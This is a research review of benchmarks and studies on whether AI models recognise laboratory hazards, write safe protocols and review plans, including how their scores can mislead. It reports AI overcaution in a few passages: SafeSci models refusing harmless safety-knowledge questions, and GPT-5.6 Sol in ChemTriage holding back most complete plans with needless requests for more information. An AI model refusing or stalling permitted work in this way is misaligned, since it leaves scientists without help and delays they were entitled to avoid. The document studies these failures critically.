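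Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that includes the correlation between two reviewers' errors. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation, then:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If the researcher's and the AI's errors had a correlation of 0.3, then at Radpour's error rates both would miss about 11.5% of hazards, nearly twice as many as if their errors were independent. In the worst case, the AI would miss everything the researcher missed, and 20% of hazards would go unnoticed, the same as with no AI review.

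#### Whether a different model helps

Using a model from another company may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models from five families judge whether the same statements were true or false, and read the judgements from the models' internal activity in two ways. With the first method, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false statements, and pairs from different families both accepted 8.9%. With the second, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families was slightly worse.

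Mixing model families made the errors less correlated, but how often both models were wrong also depended on each model's own error rate. A laboratory choosing an AI reviewer might therefore gain more from a more accurate model than from one in a different family.

Other studies also found that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more similar mistakes between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Overlapping training data is one possible reason for the similarity.

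None of these studies measured how often a model that omits a hazard while writing a protocol also misses it during a review, which is what a laboratory would most like to know. The models instead answered questions or judged statements. An omission gives the reviewer no statement to reject, so errors could overlap more between writing and review than they did in these tests. They could also overlap less, because a good review prompt can direct the model to check for things the protocol never mentions.

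Wu and colleagues found that grading with a related model did little harm in one situation. One Qwen model graded answers from two others and agreed with human experts about as well as GPT-5.5 did. But both graders had the experts' answers to compare with, which a reviewer of a new protocol would not have.

### How people work with an AI draft

Most of these systems are designed to have an engineer check the output. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that this can make the engineer's own analysis worse. The AI draft influences what the engineer thinks of as a hazard, and checking it leaves less time to look for other hazards. An engineer who does find a new one may doubt it because it wasn't in the AI draft. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the whole analysis.

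Siddique compares four ways of dividing the work:

| Arrangement | Main effect on the engineer, according to Siddique |
|---|---|
| The AI drafts the analysis and the engineer reviews it | All four problems can occur |
| The engineer and the AI work separately, then someone combines the results | The draft can't influence the engineer's search, but managers may still cut the time |
| The engineer does the analysis and the AI only formats and cross-references it | The engineer's reasoning stays independent if the AI's tasks really are separate |
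| The engineer does a first analysis and the AI looks for gaps | The engineer starts independently but may still doubt findings that the AI doesn't support |

Siddique did not test this theory on engineers, and the claim that they would spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking the AI's work is Siddique's own estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes related evidence from a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or they had a favourable attitude to AI. Adding a missing hazard to a worksheet also takes more effort than approving the rows already there.

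In *The AI Consultant* (Toomey and Cardenas, 2026), about 65 chemical engineering students analysed a reactor in teams, then used ChatGPT or Copilot to produce another HAZOP. The students found the AI useful for suggesting possibilities they might have overlooked, such as reverse flow or a vacuum forming as the vessel cooled. But it divided the process into at least 12 parts, compared with about six in the students' version, and many of its entries were generic or irrelevant. Some of its plant diagrams showed cooling water flowing into the product.

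The study relied on students' work and reflections and didn't measure how many hazards each method found. A laboratory could easily copy its order of work by having the researcher write down the hazards before seeing the AI's review. If an AI model also wrote the protocol, the researcher would need to think about the hazards of the planned experiment before reading the steps.

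## Tests of whether AI models recognise laboratory hazards

Several research groups have directly tested how well AI models know the dangers of a laboratory, which studies of AI hazard analysis in industrial plants and vehicles don't show. The groups gave models a question or a description of a laboratory and compared their answers with ones prepared in advance. These tests mostly measure knowledge, but a model that can't name a hazard when asked is unlikely to warn about it unprompted in a protocol.

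### How LabSafety Bench works

The test closest to everyday laboratory work is LabSafety Bench, which Zhou and colleagues first released in 2024. The final version has 765 multiple-choice questions on topics from US workplace safety rules, 133 of which include a picture. It also has 404 laboratory scenarios with 3,128 open-ended tasks. Experts and GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, produced the material together.

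There are two kinds of open-ended task. Hazard identification tasks describe a situation, and the model must identify the dangers. Consequence identification tasks describe an unsafe action, and the model must identify the possible consequences.

Each task has a reference list of correct points. Another language model acts as the grader and decides which of these points the answer includes. The score is the answer's coverage:

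coverage = points on the reference list that the answer includes ÷ all points on the list

For example, the reference list for the scenario with ethanol and toluene on hot plates includes fire, burns from hot containers, and the effects of breathing the vapour. GPT-4o's answer dealt only with fire, so its coverage was 33%. A longer and better explanation of the fire hazard would not have raised the score, nor would a correct warning about a hazard that wasn't on the list.

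### What the models got right and wrong

Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The best scores were as follows:

| Task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, text only | 86.55% |
| Identifying hazards in a scenario | 67.85% |
| Identifying the consequences of an unsafe action | 85.85% |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because every major developer has since released stronger models. The gap between the tasks may last longer, since it has a plausible explanation. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, so the model only has to pick it out, and a consequence task includes the dangerous action. In hazard identification, the model has to come up with the danger on its own, and this was the task on which even the best model missed almost a third of the points.

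In a HAZOP study, working out what happens if the stirrer stops is easier than thinking to ask about the stirrer, so teams use guide words to help them think of deviations. The scores suggest that these models were also better at working out the consequences of a deviation than at thinking of one. If so, a laboratory might get more from a model by giving it specific deviations to consider than by asking it for a list of hazards, although the test did not compare the two approaches.

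Commercial models did better than open models, which anyone can download, on the multiple-choice questions, but only about as well on the open-ended tasks. A laboratory that chose a model by its multiple-choice score might therefore pay for a commercial model that does no better than an open one when a researcher describes a real experiment.

#### Why some hazards were harder

In hazard identification, on average, the models covered 70.31% of the points about common hazards, 56.35% of those about the most likely incidents, and 52.91% of those about improper operation.

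Common hazards are often properties of the materials. Ethanol is flammable in any laboratory, and this fact will appear many times in a model's training data. Predicting a likely incident is harder because the model has to combine such facts with details of the scenario, such as an open container on a hot plate. Identifying improper operation is harder still, because the model has to predict what a person might do wrong. The American Chemical Society noticed the same pattern in people, who find hazardous substances easier to identify than hazardous activities.

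The accident investigations make the low score for improper operation more worrying. The students at Texas Tech knew they were making an explosive, but they got the quantity and handling wrong.

#### Comparison with people

GPT-4o outperformed the human participants in the first version of the study, which had only multiple-choice questions. A model can therefore answer more safety questions correctly than many of the people who use it for advice, and a low score alone is not a reason to ignore its output.

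The comparison is less helpful for judging whether a model could replace a person's review. Before a real experiment, people can look around the room, ask a colleague, or notice that the fume hood is full of someone else's equipment, but they can't do any of this in a written test. The result also doesn't show how people and models compare on the open-ended tasks, which were harder for the models and might have been harder for people too.

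### Longer answers score higher

Zhou and colleagues found that models listing more hazards tended to score higher. This is almost unavoidable with coverage scoring, because an extra item can match another point on the reference list but can't lower the score.

Suppose the reference list for a scenario has five hazards. One model names four hazards, three of which are on the list, and scores 60%. Another names 12, four of which are on the list, and scores 80%. Some of the second model's other eight items may be real hazards that the list omits and others may be irrelevant, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

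Zhou and colleagues also required every model to list exactly three, five or ten hazards, to separate what the models knew from the length of their answers. The rankings changed, so some of the apparent differences in knowledge had been differences in how much the models wrote.

The three lengths measure slightly different things, so none gives a definitive ranking. A limit of three mostly tests whether a model puts the important hazards first. It also caps the score when the reference list is longer. If each item covers one point, three items can cover at most 60% of a list of five. Requiring ten tests how many more hazards a model can identify, but for a simple task it may force the model to add trivial ones.

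The most relevant list length depends on how people will use the answer. A reviewer looking for anything the protocol omitted may want ten hazards and be willing to discard six. A student at the bench may read only the first few warnings in a long list and take all of them less seriously, as with overlong safety data sheets.

### How far to trust a coverage score

LabSafety Bench is a checklist, so models' scores are easy to compare, but a model can get a perfect score even if the reference lists omit hazards.

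This weakness is more serious because GPT-4o helped prepare the material. If it left a hazard out of a draft and the experts didn't notice, the reference list would lack that hazard, and other models wouldn't be penalised for omitting it. Models from different developers make some of the same mistakes, so all of their scores could be too high. The scores could also favour models that identify the same hazards as GPT-4o.

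The main defence is that experts also worked on the material. This is a good safeguard against false statements, which an expert can see and correct, but a weaker one against missing hazards, because an expert, like an engineer checking an AI draft, may not think of what has been left out. Reference lists that experts wrote before seeing a model's version would have been stronger evidence, but would have taken far longer to produce for more than 3,000 tasks.

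#### Omissions that count equally

Coverage gives every point on a list the same weight. In the hot plate scenario, an answer that mentioned only burns from hot containers would have scored 33%, the same as the answer that mentioned only fire. Most people would consider the fire more dangerous, since it could spread through the building.

Weighting the hazards by severity would address this, but teams can disagree about severity, as the two defence contractors did. A simple count is crude, but it keeps this disagreement out of the score.

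Equal weights also make it risky to treat any score as a safety threshold. A model that scored 70% by naming more of the minor hazards would not necessarily be safer to rely on than one that scored 65% but always named the most serious ones.

#### False alarms that cost nothing

Coverage scoring doesn't penalise a model for warning about a danger that doesn't exist. In the extreme case, a model could attach the same 50 warnings to every scenario and score well. The fixed-length tests address this problem best, because a model that may give only three hazards uses up one of its answers on each false one. They limit the number of false alarms but don't count them, so a model that gives two correct hazards and one absurd one scores the same as a model that gives two correct hazards and a reasonable one that isn't on the list.

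#### Language models as graders

The grader has to judge whether an answer covers a point, such as whether "Handle the glassware with care" counts as a warning about burns. If the grader accepts vague answers, every model's score will be too high, and those of the models with the vaguest answers will be inflated most. The researchers who matched the lists of risks in the warfarin trial had the same difficulty.

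One reason to use an AI grader is that each additional model produces up to 3,128 answers to mark. Grading is also easier than answering, because the grader can compare each answer with a reference list. AI graders with such a list did reasonably well in Wu and colleagues' test on car safety, but that test involved different models and a different subject.

### A test that penalises false alarms

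Researchers have also tested whether models can spot hazards in images of laboratories. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) evaluates seven models, from families including Gemini, Claude, Qwen and LLaVA. The models had to judge whether a scene was hazardous and how many hazards it contained.

The researchers scored the first judgement with precision, recall and F1, so false alarms lowered a model's score. This is fairer than coverage, but a model that labels every scene hazardous can still get a high F1. If half the scenes are hazardous, such a model has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%. If 80% are hazardous, its F1 is 89%. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the scenes were safe.

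The hazard count provides a second check, because a model can label a scene hazardous for the wrong reason. For example, it might flag a harmless beaker of water and miss a flammable solvent near a flame. The count can't fully rule this out, since a model could report two hazards in a scene that has two and be wrong about both.

When the models were given only images, their scores varied by subject. Scenes with cryogenic (extremely cold) liquids and scenes from physics laboratories were among the harder ones. LLaVA scored zero, meaning that none of its scorable answers correctly flagged a hazardous scene. The laboratories most affected by such weaknesses could miss them if they saw only an average across all subjects.

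In another comparison, the models received written descriptions of the objects in each scene and how they were arranged. Adding information about hazards to the descriptions improved LLaVA's score for recognising danger but lowered the other models' scores. The researchers suspect that models relied more on memorised shortcuts than on reasoning about the scene.

*LabShield* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tests planning as well as recognition, because a model that recognises a hazard in a picture may still fail to act on it.

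### SafeSci and questions with fixed answers

Using only questions with fixed answers avoids the problems of AI graders. *SafeSci* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this on a much larger scale, with more than 250,000 questions in seven fields, from chemistry to psychology. Its safety knowledge questions cover information that a model should provide, such as first aid for chemical exposure. Its safety risk questions cover harmful requests that a model should refuse. Only the safety knowledge questions test whether models know about accidental hazards, because the others concern deliberate misuse.

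The researchers built over 90% of the questions by inserting facts from databases, such as the toxicity of a compound, into more than 15,000 sentence templates. Language models wrote the templates and people checked them. For most of the remaining questions, which came from textbooks and other documents, one model wrote a question and another checked it. The answer had to be a sentence copied word for word from the source, which gave the models less opportunity to invent facts.

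Zhu and colleagues tested 24 models on the multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The table shows the percentage of knowledge questions that some of them answered correctly, with each figure averaged over five runs:

| Model | Chemistry | Biology | Materials | Physics | All seven fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84 | 57 | 80 | 85 | 80 |
| Intern-S1 | 75 | 71 | 79 | 73 | 76 |
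| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67 | 42 | 73 | 53 | 67 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 26 | 77 | 44 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 75 | 66 | 56 | 57 |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 56 | 9 | 61 | 39 | 45 |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 23 | 17 | 46 | 45 | 32 |

Several of these models are newer than the ones in LabSafety Bench, although they too have stronger successors. Gemini 3 Pro did best overall, with 80%. That score can't be compared directly with the 86.55% on LabSafety Bench because the questions are different. It also provides little evidence about whether newer models would be better at identifying hazards, since the models again only had to choose among answers or judge a statement.

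Fixed answers make the marking objective, but their main disadvantage is that they can't show whether a model would have thought of the hazard without a prompt. A test designer has to accept either some uncertainty in the marking or a test that doesn't check whether the model notices omissions.

#### How much of SafeSci is about laboratories

Four of the 125 tasks are specifically about laboratory safety, in chemistry, biology, materials science and physics. Together they have 2,848 questions, just over 1% of the total, while a single task on predicting which proteins are toxic has 40,000. The main results combine all the tasks within each field, so a model's chemistry score reflects its ability to design and predict molecules as well as its knowledge of safe practice.

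Many other tasks are still relevant to a protocol, such as those on flammability, storage precautions, first aid, and the conditions under which materials decompose. But most of these questions are about one substance at a time, the same weakness that the Chemical Safety Board criticised in regulators' lists of chemicals. SafeSci's task on the risks of mixing chemicals has only 48 questions. Other tasks involve chemical reactions, but they are mostly about predicting products or planning a synthesis.

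The biology questions on laboratory safety may be closer to what a protocol reviewer needs. Some come from an existing benchmark on biological protocols and cover reagent amounts and unsafe operations.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to reduce the chance that models had memorised the answers, since most large models have probably trained on the main chemistry databases. They combined facts from different databases to create questions that don't appear in any one of them. A model that can reproduce a compound's record may still fail such questions, so they better test whether it can use information it has learned.

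#### When a model refuses to answer

Some of the biology scores are too low for ignorance to explain. Guessing would get about half of the true-or-false questions right and about a quarter of any four-option multiple-choice questions, but Grok 4.1 with reasoning got 9%. It must often have given no usable answer. Refusal is a likely reason, because it refused essentially all of the harmful biology requests in the other half of the test.

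The plain-language summary of *SafeSci* explains that models sometimes refuse harmless questions out of excess caution. Zhu and colleagues think a model should not refuse if the information is on public websites or in public datasets. They also argue that a question's safety depends on its context. Someone who asks how a toxin causes harm could be planning to misuse it or could be a student deciding which gloves to wear.

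Refusal doesn't explain every low score. GPT-5.2 answered only 44% of the physics knowledge questions correctly, but it refused only about 5% of the harmful physics requests. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had one of the best biology scores even though it refused more than half of the harmful biology requests. It was apparently better at telling knowledge questions from harmful requests, or at least at answering the knowledge questions.

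A model that refuses to answer a safety question fails to help prevent an accident, but the student can see the refusal and knows to look elsewhere. An answer that leaves out a precaution is more dangerous because the student gets no such warning. A test that counts both as equally wrong ignores this difference and may make a cautious model seem more ignorant than it is.

### Whether extra training or reference material helps

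Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned three small models (trained them further) on 1.5 million examples they had created. The models' overall scores rose by 9 to 15 percentage points. Qwen3-14B's chemistry score rose from 56% to 84%, the same as that of Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model in general.

The gains did not extend to biology, where all three models got worse and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 75% to 42%. The training examples included harmful requests to refuse as well as questions to answer, so the models may have become too ready to refuse. The overall scores don't show whether this happened.

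It is also unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a real protocol. The researchers kept the training and test questions separate within each task, but built both in the same way from similar sources, so the models could have learned the style of the questions along with the chemistry. The training set had no examples for the chemistry and materials tasks on laboratory safety, so separate scores for those two tasks would be a better test of whether the models had learned something general about safety.

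A laboratory that doesn't want to train a model can give it reference material instead. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. This seems well suited to laboratory safety, because good handbooks already exist and a search could supply facts the model lacks.

Zhou and colleagues tried adding passages found by search, which often made the answers worse. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher, calls this one of the study's most interesting findings and notes that the abstract omits it. The commentary's title suggests that the added passages can distract the model from the details of the situation. A search for "toluene", for example, might return several paragraphs on its toxicity and draw the model's attention away from the hot plate.

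Retrieval also has a limitation that better search software would not remove. The software looks for passages related to the words in the question. If a protocol never mentions the waste bottle, a search based on that protocol may not return the handbook page on incompatible waste, which contains the missing warning.

The finding comes from older models, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant passages. Before relying on a model connected to its safety manual, a laboratory could test the model on past experiments with known hazards, with and without the manual, and compare how many hazards it misses.

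## Scoring the protocols and plans that AI models produce

To find out whether a model includes the right precautions in its own instructions, researchers have to judge what it writes or plans, because tests of knowledge can't show this.

The published scoring schemes resemble the three families of review:

| What researchers do | Closest kind of review | What earns credit | What earns none |
|---|---|---|---|
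| Mark the output against fixed criteria | Checklist | Including the listed items, or matching an expert's plan | A correct warning that isn't on the list |
| Alter a plan and see whether a model notices | Deviation-based | Finding the planted fault | Finding a real fault that nobody planted |
| Check the output against explicit rules or a simulation | Model-based | Staying within the limits in the rules | Handling a danger that the rules leave out |

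### Rubrics for written protocols

Some rubrics for protocols hardly cover safety. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026) describes an AI system that plans biology experiments. Its developers had two systems, each running on four models, write protocols for 47 tasks, and domain experts confirmed a score out of 100 for each of the 376 results. None of the score's five parts is for safety. They include up to 30 points for covering the required functions, up to 20 for sound experimental logic, and fewer for structure and for keeping the numerical settings in the source material.

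Graders deduct one to four points for each defect in a protocol. If they counted a missing fume hood as a defect, a protocol with only that defect could still score 96. A quantity limit might count as a setting to keep, but only if the source included it.

*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), from the laboratory software company Benchling, more closely matches how scientists use AI. In its 149 tasks, a model extends or modifies a published biology protocol, and an AI grader marks each criterion separately. The best model scored 59.2%. Modifications often introduce new hazards, as the larger batch did at Texas Tech, but the score measures the modification's overall quality and doesn't show how often models left out a precaution.

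*AI-Powered Standard Operating Procedure Generation and Optimization Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that writes procedures for chemical laboratories and reports large time savings with high standards of accuracy and safety. The time savings are easier to establish than the safety, because judging whether a procedure is safe requires noticing what it leaves out.

### LabShield: planning for a laboratory robot

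Sun and colleagues released LabShield in March 2026 to test whether models can plan safely for a robot. LabShield has 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. For each task, the model receives an instruction, along with pictures from four cameras on the robot.

The safety criteria come from the US workplace safety standard for laboratories and the international system for labelling chemicals. The US standard has little on fire and explosion, but the labelling system covers both.

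Each task has one of four safety levels:

| Level | Situation | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The task is harmless | Carry it out |
| 1 | The task is acceptable but needs care, for example because it involves glassware | Carry it out slowly, with checks |
| 2 | The instruction is acceptable, but something in the room is wrong, such as an unsealed reagent | Stop and alert a person |
| 3 | The instruction itself breaks safety rules | Refuse and explain why |

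The test has two parts. The first has 1,439 multiple-choice questions. In the second, "semi-open" part, the model names the unsafe factors and hazard patterns in the scene, chooses a safety level, explains its reasoning and writes a plan. The experts' answers use 14 categories of unsafe factor and 12 hazard patterns.

Models scored on average 32 percentage points lower on the semi-open part than on the multiple-choice questions. The scores of people trained in the field dropped by only about five points, from 92.0% to 87.3%, so the format alone probably doesn't explain the models' drop. GPT-5.2 was the highest-scoring model on the semi-open part, at 53.7%.

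#### What the 32-point drop measures

The semi-open score is a simple average of ten measures, only two of which grade the plan, so the drop does not measure how much worse models are at planning. Six of the other measures compare the model's lists of unsafe factors and hazard patterns with the experts' lists. GPT-4o scored between 21.5% and 34.0% on those six but 78.4% on one of the plan measures, which was higher than its multiple-choice score of 73.2%.

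Two of the six measures are precision and two are recall. The other two use this formula:

overlap = items on both lists ÷ items on either list

If the experts list two unsafe factors and the model lists those two plus two others, the overlap is 50%. Unlike the coverage score in LabSafety Bench, this measure penalises false alarms, but it also penalises the model for listing a real hazard that the experts forgot.

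#### How LabShield grades a plan

GPT-4o acts as the grader and marks each plan in two ways. It scores how safe and feasible the plan is, and it decides whether the plan matches one that experts wrote. The results were very different:

| | Safe and feasible | Matches the experts' plan |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88.4% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.6% | 50.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 32.9% |

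On the first measure, GPT-5.2 seems to plan almost as safely as a person. Sun and colleagues think the grader was too lenient and missed subtle safety violations in plans that sounded plausible. Some plans might instead have been safe but different from the experts'. People's plans did well on both measures, which suggests the grader was too lenient, though the people may also have been more familiar with the experts' conventions.

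An AI model that grades protocols without a reference plan might accept a fluent protocol that lacks a precaution. If the model has to compare each protocol with a reference, it may reject a good one that takes a different approach.

#### Bad instructions and bad surroundings

GPT-4o refused 88.1% of the instructions that broke safety rules, but stopped and raised an alert in only 42.9% of the scenes where the instruction was fine but something in the room was wrong. Claude 4 Sonnet had a similar gap, with 83.3% and 53.6%. A dangerous instruction is in the text, but the model has to detect a hazard such as an unsealed bottle without being told about it. Protocols present the same difficulty when the request is reasonable but involves a hazard that nobody mentioned.

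The prompt also gave the models more help than they would get in ordinary use. It told them to act as a safety robot, described the four levels, and asked for the hazards as well as a plan. Safety performance fell substantially when Sun and colleagues removed the explicit safety rules, which a scientist who asks only for a protocol does not provide.

LabShield's plans are sequences of robot actions such as picking up and pouring, so the scores don't measure how often models omit precautions from a written protocol. Newer models may also do better.

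#### Chemical knowledge and judgement at the bench

*onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026) found a similar gap between knowledge and practical judgement. Its authors work for onepot AI, which automates chemistry and tested the models on private results from its own laboratory. Leading models generally did well on questions about the properties of molecules. But all but one were worse than a simple statistical model at predicting whether reactions had worked, and none did significantly better than chance at choosing between two catalysts. These results are a reason not to infer sound judgement about a procedure from a high score on chemistry questions, although the benchmark didn't test safety.

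### Safety professionals' opinions of chatbot output

Expert graders can give credit for a good warning that a fixed rubric doesn't list. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams had product safety professionals rate ChatGPT's risk assessments. ChatGPT was better at brainstorming, but its guidance was too generic. The study covered consumer products, and a model's training data may cover their hazards better than those of a new experiment.

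Laboratory safety officers had made the same complaint informally in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, when subscribers to an American Chemical Society mailing list tried it on their own questions. Kolodziej, a safety officer at UCLA, found the general answers good but the technical ones problematic (Kolodziej 2022, *ChatGPT and Chemical Safety*). Another subscriber criticised a procedure for containing only "generalized warnings that smack of SDS [safety data sheet] boilerplate". Stuart replied that a well-informed chatbot could still help bench workers and safety staff phrase their questions in a common language, but that risk decisions would always need professional judgement (Stuart 2022, *ChatGPT and Chemical Safety*).

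These were first impressions of a model that is now four years old. The complaint still matters for scoring, because boilerplate that a safety officer would reject could get full marks on a checklist.

### Protocols with planted faults

Researchers can also introduce a fault into a sound protocol and see whether a model finds it. The answers are easier to mark because the researchers know where the fault is.

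People also find it difficult to spot errors in biological protocols. On BioLP-Bench, which tests this skill, human experts scored 38.4% and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1%, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). A laboratory therefore can't assume that an expert reviewer will catch most of the errors in an AI-generated protocol.

*BioPRM* (2026) has models check biological protocols step by step. GPT-6-luna found 57% of the faulty steps and wrongly flagged 8% of the correct ones. Because most steps are correct, only 41% of the steps it flagged were faulty. When it judged whole protocols, it wrongly flagged 43% of those without a planted error. A researcher who got that many false alarms might soon stop reading the model's warnings.

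*LabCompiler* (2026) comes closer to measuring omissions, because its planted faults include deleted critical steps. The model has to repair the protocol, and an AI grader scores each repair from 0 to 2. Two experts separately scored a sample that included 2,000 of these protocols without seeing the AI grades. Across all the tasks they checked, the experts' average scores were within two percentage points of the AI grader's. This supports the AI grader's averages, but disagreements about individual repairs could have cancelled out.

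A test that deletes steps from a protocol can only show whether a model restores what the original contained. If the original never included a quantity limit, a model could restore the protocol perfectly and still leave the limit out.

#### One plan with three sets of records

*ChemTriage* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses published syntheses from 34 papers to make 102 cases, three from each paper. The three cases share the same plan, but one of the laboratory's records is altered so that it supports the plan, lacks a necessary fact or contradicts the plan. The correct responses are, respectively, to approve the plan, ask a person for the missing fact, and reject the plan. For example, a plan might call for a fixed volume of a reagent, and the batch certificate could show the right concentration, no concentration, or one so low that the volume would supply less than half the amount needed.

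Zhang and colleagues compared three AI reviewers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol working alone. Another was a committee of AI specialists in areas such as toxicology, fire safety and equipment. The third, ChemTriage, lists each requirement, links it to the record that supports it, and calls a stronger model only when the first check finds no clear failure or doesn't finish. The table shows how often each gave the correct response:

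| Reviewer | Approved supported plans | Asked for the missing fact | Rejected contradicted plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 16% | 85% | 79% |
| Committee | 52% | 14% | 76% |
| ChemTriage | 38% | 85% | 91% |

Sol caught 85% of the omissions, but it requested more information on most plans whether or not anything was missing, including 81% of the complete ones. A score that counted only caught omissions would have rated Sol as highly as ChemTriage.

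The committee cost about nine times as much as Sol alone and still did badly on missing facts. Some of its mistakes came from ordinary software. In one case, the model making the final judgement rejected a plan whose quantities and conditions didn't match the published procedure. A program then discarded the specialists' objections because they weren't linked to the records in the required way. The program was set to approve any plan with no remaining objections, and when the researchers reran that step, it approved the plan regardless of the model's decision. As at the Williams plant, reviewers found the problem, but their finding was lost because of how the work was organised.

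#### Evidence that omissions are harder to notice

Zhang and colleagues also compared records that simply lacked a value with records that stated the value was missing. Stating the gap reduced wrongful approvals from five to two of 24 for a version of Sol that listed every requirement, and from four to three for a version of ChemTriage. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that unstated gaps are harder to catch.

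When the researchers gave them one quantity at a time, Sol and a cheaper model both caught all 16 missing values. They did worse when they had to work out which facts mattered in a whole plan. A laboratory might therefore get better results by asking a model about each requirement separately. On 30 development cases, having Sol list the requirements increased its correct answers from 25 to 29.

The scoring could also count caution against a reviewer. In one case, the AI review held back a plan to heat material in a sealed container because the records didn't confirm how full the container could safely be. The reference answer was to approve the plan, so the hold counted as an error. It could equally have been a useful safety question, but it wasn't about the record the researchers had changed.

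Many of the altered records determined both whether the synthesis would work and whether it could hurt someone. The plans also came from published papers, so the study measured how well AI models review plans, not how safely they write them.

### Safety checks built into chemistry agents

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as databases and laboratory equipment, to carry out a task. Developers have built several kinds of safety check into chemistry agents. These checks usually return a warning or stop the work instead of giving a score, but they resemble the three families of review.

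*ChemCrow* (2023) describes an early agent with two list-based checks. The first, mainly a defence against misuse, looks up a molecule on lists of chemical weapons and their ingredients, and stops the agent if it finds a match. The second, more relevant to accidents, retrieves data from PubChem, a public chemical database, and has a language model summarise the main safety points, including risks to the person doing the work. It covers one molecule at a time, so it has the same weakness as other lists of single chemicals.

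*Risks of AI Scientists* (2024) explains that CLAIRify, another chemistry agent, constrains the order of steps in a synthesis. These constraints address some of the same problems as the guide words "before" and "after" in a HAZOP. They can catch a misplaced step if the developers wrote a rule for it.

*SciTrace* (2026) uses a more open-ended check. Before an agent runs an experiment, a language model checks the plan for hazardous reagents, unsafe settings and misuse of equipment. The model also receives any warnings from the earlier planning stage and returns a risk level and a recommended action. This could catch hazardous combinations that no list includes, but only if the model recognizes them. Its prompt covers the reagents, settings and tools in the plan but includes no specific instruction to look for omissions.

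Some checks that sound like safety reviews cover only whether an AI agent has permission to act. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that chose measurements on a real instrument within limits that people had approved. Its developers explain that the checks control which actions reach the instrument but do not assess whether the experiment is hazardous. They suggest adding a separate chemical safety agent, El Agente Seguro, to assess hazards before people approve the limits.

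*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) proposes a model-based check that draws on *Safe-SDL*, with limits on container volumes and stirring speeds and rules about incompatible reagents. Such a check can catch an overfilled flask even if the protocol has no volume limit. But a plan can pass the check even if it contains no warnings for the people who load the reagents and empty the waste.

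### LabBuilder and the layout of the room

A protocol's text usually leaves out where things are. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LabBuilder*, address this with a system that turns a description of an experiment into a protocol and then into a three-dimensional laboratory layout. It scores the layout on four safety constraints:

- Flammable reagents are away from heat sources.
- Reagents are in appropriate storage.
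- Incompatible chemicals are apart.
- Glassware is away from the edges of tables.

When a rule requires a certain distance, a layout that comes close gets partial credit. This helps the software improve a layout gradually, but a solvent at half the safe distance from a flame isn't necessarily half as safe.

Cao and colleagues tested LabBuilder on 30 experiments against other layout programs. One of them, Holodeck+, received the same protocol information, including the safety constraints. The scores run from 0 to 1:

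| | LabBuilder | Holodeck+ |
|---|---|---|
| All required items present | 0.833 | 0.733 |
| Flammables away from heat | 0.725 | 0.723 |
| Appropriate storage | 0.801 | 0.000 |
| Incompatible chemicals apart | 0.716 | 0.613 |
| Glassware away from edges | 0.364 | 0.041 |

Holodeck+ scored zero on storage even though it had the safety constraints, so giving a system the rules doesn't guarantee that its plan will follow them.

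The safety scores also partly measure completeness, because any layout that lacks a required item gets zero for safety. Dividing each score by the share of complete layouts removes this effect. For flammables, the result is 0.87 for LabBuilder and 0.99 for Holodeck+. Among complete layouts, Holodeck+ therefore kept flammable reagents away from heat more reliably, a difference the combined score does not show.

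LabBuilder also has an advantage because it repeatedly adjusts its layouts to satisfy the same kinds of constraint that the test measures. Its high scores show that the adjustments work, but not that the four constraints cover what matters. Cao and colleagues say that it doesn't yet check equipment specifications such as heating ranges or fume hood ratings. LabBuilder could therefore put a reagent in an unsuitable fume hood and still get a good score.

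### Whether scores reflect potential harm

None of these studies weights each omission by how badly it could hurt someone. LabBuilder comes closest by averaging the three worst cases for critical risks, so many safe arrangements are less likely to mask a dangerous one.

LabShield separates dangerous scenes from harmless ones and reports how often a model underestimates the danger. GPT-5.2 underestimated it in 32.9% of the scenes in the two most dangerous levels, compared with 5.5% for people. This may be the most useful safety figure in the study, but it isn't one of the ten measures in the overall score. That score also gives as much credit for naming a minor unsafe factor as for naming a lethal one.

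ChemTriage's main accuracy figure gives equal weight to supported, incomplete and contradictory cases. Wrongly approving a dangerous plan therefore lowers a reviewer's score by as much as catching a contradiction irrelevant to safety raises it. Zhang and colleagues also report wrongful approvals and unnecessary delays separately, so a laboratory can decide which matters more to it.

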